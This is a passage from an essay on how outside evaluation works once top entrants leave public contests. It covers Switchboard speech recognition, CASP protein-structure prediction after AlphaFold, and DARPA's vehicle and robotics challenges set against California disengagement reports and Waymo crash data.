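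They also asked visitors at a speech conference to look at pairs of transcripts and pick the one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 cases, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The machine's mistakes therefore looked much like human ones in writing, but a technical fault meant that nobody could listen to the recordings. Church and Hestness remain sceptical about such comparisons. Two people who transcribe a phrase differently may simply disagree about what they heard, whereas a computer may make a mistake that no person would, and the word error rate counts both in the same way.

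The choice of human baseline continued to matter. In 2020 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced that its system had outperformed people, with an error rate of 5.0%. MediaBUZZ's *AI outperforms humans in speech recognition* (2020) reports that the institute put the human error rate at about 5.5%, which is between Microsoft's and IBM's figures for people.

### Errors in the answer key

In 2021 IBM reported a new record, which Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) described in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". By then, the best published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%.

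Much of the remaining error came from the answer key and the scoring rules. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the official transcripts for *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*. Most corrections involved contractions. A script supplied with the test had expanded them all, so a spoken "I'm" appeared in the key as "I am". With the corrected key, the error rate of IBM's system fell from 4.4% to 2.7%. Further scoring changes, such as ignoring murmurs like "uh-huh", lowered it to 2.3%.

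Faria and colleagues then scored commercial transcription services by the same method. The best human service had an error rate of 4.3%, nearly twice that of IBM's system. Any bias in the corrections should have favoured people, because the linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the output of any machine. However, IBM's system had the official start and end times of each utterance, while the human services had to work from the full recordings. Having these times lowered the error rate of Google's commercial system by 1.3 points, the most of any commercial system tested. They probably don't explain all of IBM's lead over the best human service, which was 2.0 points. By 2022, a machine had clearly beaten ordinary paid transcribers on this test, although it had trained on other calls by most of the speakers and its developers had tuned its settings on the test itself.

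The same comparison shows how much human accuracy depends on price. The service with the 4.3% error rate charged $2.75 a minute for a word-for-word transcript. The same company's "first draft" cost $0.79 a minute and had an error rate of 13.0%. The first draft did not label the speakers, which made it harder to score fairly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. About 97% of the words in each version were correct, and the errors in the cheaper one were mostly missing words.

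### What the end of the series changed

Progress continued after the telephone tests ended. The best error rate on the Switchboard recordings fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 8.0% in 2015 and 4.3% in 2021. Stolcke and Droppo attribute the recent gains to deep neural networks, together with more data and computing power. The old programmes still helped, because companies trained their systems on speech collected for those programmes. Of the roughly 1,975 hours of speech IBM used in 2017, 1,698 came from Fisher, a collection of telephone calls from the early 2000s. It is impossible to know whether annual tests would have made progress faster.

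Progress alone would also have led to an argument about human performance. The ImageNet organisers faced the same difficulty while their contest was still running, because their two human labellers differed so much in accuracy. Mistakes in an answer key matter more as systems improve, whether or not a contest is still running. The end of the series also did not create the gap between test scores and everyday performance. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's Gap" after Jack Godfrey, who observed that systems did far better in standard academic contests than on the tasks that governments and companies cared about.

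The clearest loss was the supply of new recordings. NIST had used different calls in 2002, 2003 and 2004, but developers who wanted to compare their results with earlier work had to go back to the calls from 2000. They knew these calls well, could tune their systems on them, and could choose whether to report the harder half. If NIST had held a new round in 2016, Microsoft and IBM could have submitted transcripts of the same unfamiliar calls by the same date. NIST could also have decided beforehand how to measure human performance. The companies might still have disagreed about what counted as parity, but they would have based their arguments on the same human transcripts.

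The answer key was also maintained less well, though the decline was smaller than one might expect. NIST had improved the word lists used in scoring for its 2003 and 2004 rounds, but the Linguistic Data Consortium kept distributing the older files with the 2000 test. Switching to the newer lists lowers the error of IBM's record system by 0.24 points. That is more than twice the margin by which Microsoft's system beat its human transcribers in 2016, although the newer lists might have helped the transcribers too. The much larger problem with contractions dated from the original test, and NIST's later rounds had not corrected it in those files.

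Finally, the field lost an organiser who could move everyone on to harder speech. *Challenging the Boundaries of Speech Recognition* observed that by 2019 the public believed speech recognition was solved, even though systems still struggled with accents and emotional speech. *Evaluation of Off-the-shelf Speech Recognizers Across Diverse Dialogue Domains* (2020) tested commercial and other ready-made systems and found that they did poorly with background noise or specialised vocabulary. Beaver writes in AAAI's magazine that claims of human parity do not seem to hold in real applications, especially for second-language speakers.

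NIST has not resumed general tests of English transcription. Its *Past Projects* list, updated in August 2026, includes Rich Transcription, the keyword searches and OpenSAT. Two other series, on recognising who is speaking and which language they are using, began in 1996, according to NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007). Neither is on the list of past projects, which suggests that both continue, but the list is incomplete and neither series measures transcription. Church and colleagues describe a wider shift from government-led tests to benchmarks that researchers create and adopt themselves.

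Anyone can still compare the speech systems that companies sell. At early 2022 prices, running the whole Switchboard test through the services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft cost about $19 in total. But the most accurate system that Faria and colleagues examined was IBM's research system, which was not one of these products, and they could score it only because IBM agreed to share its transcripts.

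## What happened to the protein structure contest after DeepMind's victories?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Laboratories can work out the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this may take months or years. Since the 1960s, researchers have therefore tried to compute the shape from the order of the amino acids. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested their methods every two years since 1994. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem that CASP began with. The contest continued without DeepMind and moved to harder problems, but a few years later it ran short of money.

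### How a round works

The proteins to be predicted, called targets, come from laboratories that are about to publish a new structure. The laboratories tell the organisers about the structure in advance and keep it secret until the predictions are in. In its call for targets for 2026, CASP ruled out disclosing structures in papers, preprints or conference materials, or releasing them in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. Kryshtafovych (2024), one of the organisers, reported that the 2024 round lost two targets because preprints had appeared and three because there was no structure to compare the predictions with.

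The organisers then publish the order of the amino acids. In 2022 automatic servers had 72 hours to return a structure, while other groups usually had three weeks and could use human judgement. The 2024 round added stages for complexes, which consist of several chains. Groups first had to work out how many copies of each chain a complex contained, as researchers often must. After two weeks the organisers gave them the numbers and they tried again. Two weeks later they received about 8,000 computer-generated models of each target and had one week for a final attempt.

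Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. CASP (2026) bars assessors from entering the parts of the contest they judge and tells entrants not to contact them. The 2024 schedule listed the assessment as blind and included a meeting before the conference at which the assessors saw "open cards", presumably the names of the groups. CASP then publishes all the predictions and scores, and a journal publishes the assessors' papers.

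Anyone can enter the contest without handing over their software, but they must describe their method in writing to be recognized by the assessors or to give a talk at the conference. In 2024, 110 research groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

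### Scoring a shape

The best-known score for a single protein is GDT_TS ("global distance test, total score"). Software lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom.) GDT_TS is the average of the four shares. If a prediction places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, its score is 82.

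On this scale, a random structure scores about 20 to 30, a correctly folded one about 50, and one as accurate as an experiment about 90. These figures come from the organisers' report on the 2022 round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2023).

An older measure, root mean square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so a few large errors can dominate it. If 190 of the 200 amino acids are off by half an ångström and a loose tail of ten is off by 20, the deviation is 4.5 ångströms, which looks poor. GDT_TS is 95, because the tail counts only as ten misplaced amino acids.

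The assessors rank groups differently. For single proteins in 2022, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, combined several measures and converted them to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations better or worse a prediction is than the average for that target. They excluded very poor predictions, recalculated the z-scores and added up only the positive ones, so that groups wouldn't lose points for risky attempts that failed. But this ranking only compares groups with each other, so the best prediction for a very hard target may still be wrong.

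### Why scientists believed AlphaFold

DeepMind first entered in 2018 with the original AlphaFold. That year, for the first time, entrants computed the correct fold for most targets, with the help of a kind of neural network already widely used for images. In 2020 DeepMind returned with a redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, which produced by far the most accurate results. The best predictions from any group for each target that year had a median GDT_TS above 90 and an average just below 90, and the organisers judged them competitive with experiments for about two-thirds of single proteins.

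AlphaFold 2 also did nearly as well on proteins with no relative of known structure to use as a template as it did on easier ones. CASP had always assessed the two kinds separately, but stopped in 2022.

If DeepMind had simply announced these numbers itself, scientists would have had good reasons to doubt them. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on structures in the Protein Data Bank, so a fair test on published proteins would have had to exclude those in the training data and their close relatives. DeepMind could also have picked proteins that suited its program. In CASP, the organisers chose the targets, the structures were not public when DeepMind submitted its predictions, and dozens of other groups worked on the same targets. Scientists also knew from thirteen earlier rounds what normal progress looked like.

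DeepMind wanted this kind of evidence too, according to John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP. In *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, he told Scientific American that the company saw protein folding as a problem that would let them "genuinely show themselves" whether they had succeeded.

### Running AlphaFold without DeepMind

DeepMind did not take part in CASP in 2022. By then it had described AlphaFold 2 in detail and let other researchers use it, so the contest could still test the program on new proteins. Arne Elofsson's group at Stockholm University ran every target through a standard installation to provide a baseline, and the ColabFold server did much the same.

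No group stood out as DeepMind had in 2020. Simpkin and colleagues found that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some form and did substantially better than the standard version. These groups' GDT_TS scores were at least 10% higher for about a third of the targets, mainly because they had the program generate many more candidate structures and, in most cases, prepared its input more carefully. As with language models and their harnesses, the same program could give quite different results depending on who ran it and how.

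The organisers asked DeepMind about this gap, and the company ran the targets internally. Its results were very similar to the best entries. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention this in their report on the round, but left the scores out of their charts because they were unofficial. That was sensible, since DeepMind had run the test itself after the contest. Still, anyone who judged AlphaFold 2 by the baseline alone would have underestimated it.

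The evidence about 2024 is less direct. The contents list of the book of methods from CASP (2024) has no group named after DeepMind or Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun off. Either company could still have entered, because groups can choose names that give no hint of their employer (one was called "orangeballs"), and the book includes only groups that sent in a description.

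DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024, during the round, and Elofsson entered predictions from its public server. The server accepted at most 5,000 amino acids or RNA and DNA units, so for larger targets he joined overlapping fragments. It also didn't offer every small molecule in the contest, so when one was missing he ran the most similar one available and then laid the correct molecule over it. His results therefore partly reflected these workarounds as well as AlphaFold 3.

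CASP kept growing, from 165 registered groups in 2022 to 269 in 2026. Partway through the 2026 season it had received RNA predictions from 103 groups, compared with 42 in 2022. The page that gives the 2026 registration count doesn't name the groups, so it is unclear from that page whether DeepMind or Isomorphic took part.

### What the 2024 round found

For single proteins, the best scores hardly improved between 2022 and 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think there was little left to gain, because the predictions already agreed with the laboratory structures about as well as experimental error allowed. One of the assessors used predictions to suggest possible improvements to three of the laboratory structures. Errors in the reference answers now partly limited the scores, as they had in speech recognition. The assessors' paper, *CASP16 protein monomer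 structure prediction assessment*, reports that for every target, at least one group predicted the fold correctly. Large proteins were still harder. Of the 21 structures or parts of structures whose best score was below 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

Other areas had stalled well short of experimental accuracy. For complexes, CASP scores how well a prediction reproduces the contacts between chains, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and false contacts. In 2024, the best predictions had a median score of about 0.8. That was slightly higher than in 2022, but the assessors thought easier targets might explain some of the gain.

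Predictions were especially weak for complexes of an antibody attached to its target. AlphaFold gets much of its information from related proteins in other species, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. An antibody and its target usually have no such shared history. The most successful group combined an older, physics-based method with several versions of AlphaFold, and its predictions were still poor for three of the eight antibody complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30% of all complexes as highly challenging, especially antibody complexes, and found that each group got only about a quarter of these right.

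RNA, a relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes. In CASP's 2024 round, which had 42 RNA targets, the best deep learning methods predicted these shapes no better than traditional methods did. This was the clearest contrast with claims, mentioned in CASP's call for targets, that deep learning had solved the structures of nucleic acids, the family that includes RNA and DNA. Almost all predictions were poor when there was no similar known structure to start from. Groups usually found the standard pairs that hold an RNA molecule's double helices together, but they mostly missed the unusual pairs. For one typical target, even the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs observed in the laboratory. A later Kaggle contest led to much the same conclusion.

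Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the main reason is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If they are right, a better program may not be enough, and progress will depend partly on how many new structures laboratories can afford to determine.

The contest also tested how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Two pharmaceutical companies, Roche and Idorsia, supplied more than 200 structures, mostly involving well-known drug targets. AlphaFold 3, included as a control, comfortably outperformed every group that entered. Without it, the results would have understated how well the best available methods performed. Even so, only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were within 1 ångström, the accuracy the organisers think a chemist would need when choosing which compound to make next. The organisers also warned that the targets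 were fairly easy, because the archive already held similar proteins and fragments of many of the molecules.

Groups did badly at ranking molecules by how strongly they bind. The organisers report a Kendall's τ of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing. If there are no ties, 71% of pairs were in the right order. Groups did no better in a second stage, when the organisers gave them the real structures.

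These results don't imply that DeepMind had exaggerated. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found the program slightly better than AlphaFold 2 methods on protein complexes, and its developers' own benchmark had suggested a small improvement on proteins. The contest added a comparison of about 200 methods on the same unpublished structures, so it could show which problems were hard for everyone, not only for one company's program.

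CASP changed its 2026 round in response. It gave immune complexes their own category and asked laboratories for difficult cases, including RNA without known relatives and unusually large proteins. It generally wanted structures that AlphaFold 3 could not already predict well. No similarly revised contest followed NIST's telephone tests.

Choosing targets this way may cause scores to fall from one round to the next even if the methods have improved, because the targets are harder. And if laboratories choose proteins on which AlphaFold 3 has failed, a rival that is equally good overall but makes different mistakes will look better than AlphaFold 3. The new targets are better suited to finding where methods fail than to comparing AlphaFold 3 with its rivals.

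### A gift from a former entrant

CASP depended on funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. The grant paid for finding targets, running the website, checking predictions and calculating scores. At that rate, each two-year round would cost about $1.3 million, or roughly $10 for each prediction in 2024. This excludes the much larger cost of determining the structures, which the laboratories bear.

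Bigler (2021) wrote on the website of the NIH institute behind the grant that CASP helped researchers test methods "rigorously and objectively" and had inspired similar contests. In September 2024, before the grant period ended, the organisers called the funding situation "extremely tight" and said they did not expect to pay for outstanding entrants to attend the conference. On 19 July 2025, seven weeks after the end date on the grant record, they announced on CASP's *Message Board* (2025) that Google DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift" to help until they found longer-term funding. They did not state the amount. CASP's website still named the NIH institute as its sponsor in autumn 2026, but that alone does not prove there was a new grant.

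DeepMind had an interest in the results. It had won the contest, most of the leading entries still built on its programs, and the organisers were using AlphaFold 3 to decide which targets were hard enough. CASP also listed John Jumper, one of the creators of AlphaFold 2, on its scientific advisory board, with DeepMind as his affiliation.

A donor would find it hard to change a CASP score, because laboratories supply the answers, separate assessors judge the predictions, and anyone can download and rescore them. An unconditional gift also gives the donor less influence than a yearly payment it could stop. In November 2025, after the gift, the organisers published their critical account of the 2024 round, including AlphaFold 3's weak results on RNA. This is only mildly reassuring, because the results had been public since December 2024.

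A donor could more easily influence what the contest tests, or whether it takes place. Organisers who hope for another gift might hesitate to add a category in which the donor's program does badly. The 2026 categories show no sign of this, since they focus on the failures of AlphaFold and similar programs. But the arrangement made a neutral test depend, at least for a time, on the goodwill of a company whose programs it measured.

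### A successor that outsiders cannot run

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members had moved to other projects at Google or to Isomorphic, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Jumper had announced in June that he was joining Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, would follow him.

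Moult was not surprised, because DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do, and he doubted that the break-up would slow anyone down. Other groups had already built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, and DeepMind kept its prediction server and public database online. His view is reasonable for the programs DeepMind has released, but less reassuring for newer ones, because the most prominent successor is secret.

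On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic published a 27-page report on IsoDDE, a drug discovery system. The company claimed that IsoDDE predicted the structures of antibodies attached to their targets better than any earlier method. It also claimed that the system predicted how strongly drugs bind better than both physics-based methods and Boltz-2, an open program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules that differed greatly from its training data, IsoDDE was twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, according to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. The 2024 round had revealed serious weaknesses in all these areas.

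Independent scientists took the claims seriously. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how the system works. Its drug-development deals could be worth billions of pounds, so it has a strong reason to keep its methods from competitors.

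The secrecy also makes the most impressive result hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot confirm that the test molecules were unlike the training data without knowing what the training data were. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, said that Isomorphic might have had access to drug companies' private structures, and that nobody outside could tell how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still making progress with public data. Both views are informed guesses. Isomorphic also told the magazine that it has versions of IsoDDE other than the one in the report, some for work with partners, so the published scores may not describe the system those partners use.

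A day after the report came out, a rival company, Deep Origin (2026), congratulated Isomorphic on "catching up" and said that it had shown the same level of performance the previous August on a public benchmark, Runs N' Poses. Deep Origin sells drug-discovery services, so it had a commercial interest in making this claim. Both companies had reported their own scores, and no outside scorer had compared their systems under the same conditions.

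CASP offered a way to do that. Registration for the 2026 round, which included immune complexes and drug-like molecules, opened seven weeks after the IsoDDE report. The organisers held the conference on the results in Rome from 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures.

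The news came from the supercomputing centre, so it is an entrant's own summary of a ranking made by others. The summary includes places but not accuracy figures. Even the most successful group of 2024 did poorly on three of the eight targets in this category, so a first place could mean that EnsembleFold had largely solved the problem or only that it failed less often than the others.

The ranking also doesn't show whether EnsembleFold predicts antibodies better or worse than IsoDDE. Isomorphic bases its claim on its own tests, whereas the Tianjin team was ranked on structures that were secret when it made its predictions. If Isomorphic did not enter CASP, protecting its software can hardly be the whole reason, because CASP asks entrants for their predictions and a description of their method, and the program can stay on the company's computers.

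## What replaced the DARPA contests for driverless cars and robots?

DARPA held only three contests for driverless vehicles, in 2004, 2005 and 2007, whereas CASP continued after its most famous winner left. Since then, outsiders have had to judge driverless vehicles mainly from companies' reports to regulators and from crash statistics. Crash statistics are a much better guide to safety than a race was, but they are of little use for comparing companies.

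### Three races

The first race took place on 13 March 2004, on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Fifteen vehicles qualified to compete for $1 million. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* records that none finished and that the best covered only 7.5 miles. The next day DARPA announced a second race. DARPA (2014) later credited the failed event with bringing together the engineers, students and hobbyists who went on to solve the problem.

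In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile course through the Mojave Desert, with a ten-hour time limit and a $2 million prize. Five finished, four of them in under seven and a half hours, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford University team had modified. Vision Systems Design's *Stanford’s Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* gives its time as 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, 11 minutes and 42 seconds faster than the next vehicle.

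The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. The cars had to merge, overtake, park and get through junctions on a 60-mile course at an air force base in California. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 35 teams competed in the qualifying rounds and 11 in the final, and that 150 officials judged the driving by California's driver handbook. Six cars finished. Boss, a Chevrolet from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won $2 million, finishing in just over four hours, and Stanford came second.

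Anyone who watched the first two races could see how much the technology had improved in a year and a half. The failures were as public as the successes, and no team had chosen the course. The order of the leaders was less certain. Stanley won by less than 3% of its own time, and each vehicle drove the course only once, so a second run might have had a different winner. In 2007, officials considered traffic violations as well as speed. A press report, *Carnegie Mellon and GM's Boss Wins DARPA Urban Challenge* (2007), called their method secretive and subjective, and doubted the public would ever learn exactly why Boss had won. DARPA's accounts of the finish differ. Its current page has Boss crossing the line first, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's car, but an older page has Stanford's car arriving a minute before Boss. A staggered start, like the one in 2005, could explain how a car crossed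 the line first with a slower time.

None of the races could show that a car was safe. In the United States, a vehicle has a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, and the six cars that finished the 2007 race drove about 360 miles in total. A car that crashed 100 times as often as an average human driver would have had a 98% chance of driving 60 miles without a crash.

Several of the people behind the winning cars moved into industry. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, joined him there and later co-founded Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company. Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. General Motors, which had backed Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, later bought Waymo's rival Cruise. These companies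 tested their cars on public roads, and each chose its own routes.

### Counting takeovers

In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested driverless cars on its roads to report their mileage and "disengagements" every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over to operate the car safely.

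People quickly began using the reports to rank companies. For 2020, The Robot Report ranked Waymo first, with 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520, while Amazon's Zoox had 1,627. Given the miles they drove, Waymo must have reported about 21 disengagements and Cruise about 27. Two more at Waymo would have put Cruise first, so the order of the top two meant very little. Others treated the reports as a safety test. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, cited 124 failures in 635,868 miles at Waymo and 178 in 3,125 miles at Delphi, a car parts maker.

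Even large differences could be misleading. Suppose companies A and B test cars with identical software for 100,000 miles each. The software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 5,000 miles on busy city streets. A tests only in the suburbs, so its drivers have to prevent 2 crashes, while B tests only in the city, so its drivers have to prevent 20. B also tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, which adds 80 takeovers. A's more relaxed drivers add only 3, which A decides were not necessary for safety and leaves out of its report.

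| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 2 | 20 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 3 | 80 |
| Disengagements reported | 2 | 100 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 50,000 | 1,000 |

A now looks 50 times as good as B, although the cars are the same. The choice of route accounts for a factor of 10, B's greater caution for a factor of 2, and A's narrower definition for a factor of 2.5. B looks worse partly because it takes more care and reports more fully.

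The companies made similar objections. They argued that the figures lacked context because each company tested in its own way, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick. The article adds that the measure rewarded testing on easy roads and gave no credit for simulation. Other critics suspected that the companies were reporting too little, and VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* mentions complaints that the definition left companies room to withhold incidents. In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (2020), the journalist Andrew Hawkins described how widely people disliked the reports, but he also saw them as a reminder of how little else there was to measure progress by.

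When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released the last figures under the old rule, covering 9 million test miles, it warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars in commercial service, so a company's most advanced vehicles could disappear from the figures just as the public started riding in them.

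California dropped disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The old definition did not clearly cover these takeovers, which helps explain why companies counted disengagements differently. Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. The industry proposed this measure, which still lets each company decide what counts as a malfunction.

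Some of the other new measures leave less room for judgement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report when a test car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Crash statistics would miss these failures, and the DMV had previously learned of them only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes.

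### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. They don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can count a company's crashes but usually can't calculate its crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in its study summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that no other company does.

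Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers took a lot of work because the two were reported differently. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, whereas until 2025 a driverless car company had to report even a scrape on the underside of a car entering a car park. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes qualified.

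Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. Because there were so few crashes, random variation alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The method probably understated Waymo's advantage, because it counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the gap between cities may reflect differences in what gets reported to the police.

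Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It focuses on more serious crashes, which people are more likely to report. The rates below are the number of vehicles in such crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

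Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash, but the mileage includes both vehicles. Nationally, police reports show 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo is right to count vehicles, since its own rate also counts each of its vehicles that crashes.

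Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. That estimate is national, and the true share may vary by city, but without this correction the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be as low as 85%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

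The average human driver is also fairly easy to beat, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to show how its cars change the existing level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is reasonable, but a city choosing between driverless taxis and professional drivers would want a different comparison. Waymo's adjustment also doesn't account for the time of day, and its cars have driven little in snow. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

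Even so, the main result is convincing. The insurers' institute used a different method and a shorter period, and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. Waymo also publishes the data behind its figures, and the crash reports are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation, though they still have to trust the mileage Waymo reports.

For a passenger or a regulator, this is far more useful than the result of a race, because tens of millions of miles in real traffic can show how often a car hurts people in a way that 60 miles on an air force base cannot. But only Waymo has such a result. Teoh and his colleagues attributed 50 of the crashes they counted to Cruise, but without Cruise's mileage they could not tell whether that was many or few. A company whose cars do badly can now withhold its mileage, whereas in 2007 anyone could see that five of the eleven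 finalists had failed to finish.

California's new rules should help, because they require every company to report its mileage in commercial service as well as in testing. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for each company in the state, though they would still have to adjust for different routes. Teoh and colleagues warn, however, that reading crash descriptions by hand will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

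Crash reports also depend on the company's honesty. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. In the Urban Challenge, DARPA's own officials watched the cars.

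### The Robotics Challenge without Schaft

DARPA returned to public contests with its Robotics Challenge, for robots that could help after disasters. In the trials near Miami in December 2013, 16 teams attempted eight tasks, such as climbing a ladder and driving a vehicle. The robot from Schaft, a small Tokyo company that Google had recently bought, scored 27 points out of 32. The runner-up scored 20, as Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports. Google also owned Boston Dynamics, which supplied robots to several other teams. Popular Science's *Google Rumored to be Pulling its Team From the DARPA Robotics Challenge* noted that this made Google both a competitor and a contractor.

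In March 2014 Schaft gave up DARPA's money but stayed in the contest. DARPA's *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* (2014) announced that this freed funds for other teams, and DARPA added three teams with eight points each to the list of finalists. Schaft withdrew altogether in June, saying it wanted to concentrate on its first commercial product, according to *Google Drops Out of DARPA* (2014). IEEE Spectrum had reported in March that observers were speculating that Google did not want ties with the US military. This may have played a part, but Schaft had stopped taking military money three months before it withdrew, so the funding alone cannot explain its departure.

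KAIST, a South Korean team, won the $2 million prize at the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. It was one of the three teams that had become finalists when Schaft gave up its funding. The finals showed that KAIST's robot was the best of those that competed, and spectators could see which tasks the other robots still failed. Eighteen months earlier, Schaft had scored 27 points to KAIST's 8, and nobody could tell whether KAIST had since overtaken Schaft or only the teams that remained. The old scores could not settle this, because the finals had a different format and Schaft had presumably kept improving its robot. DARPA could not enter Schaft's robot without the team's cooperation, whereas other groups had been able to run AlphaFold 2 in CASP without DeepMind.

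## When can outsiders measure systems whose makers do not enter?

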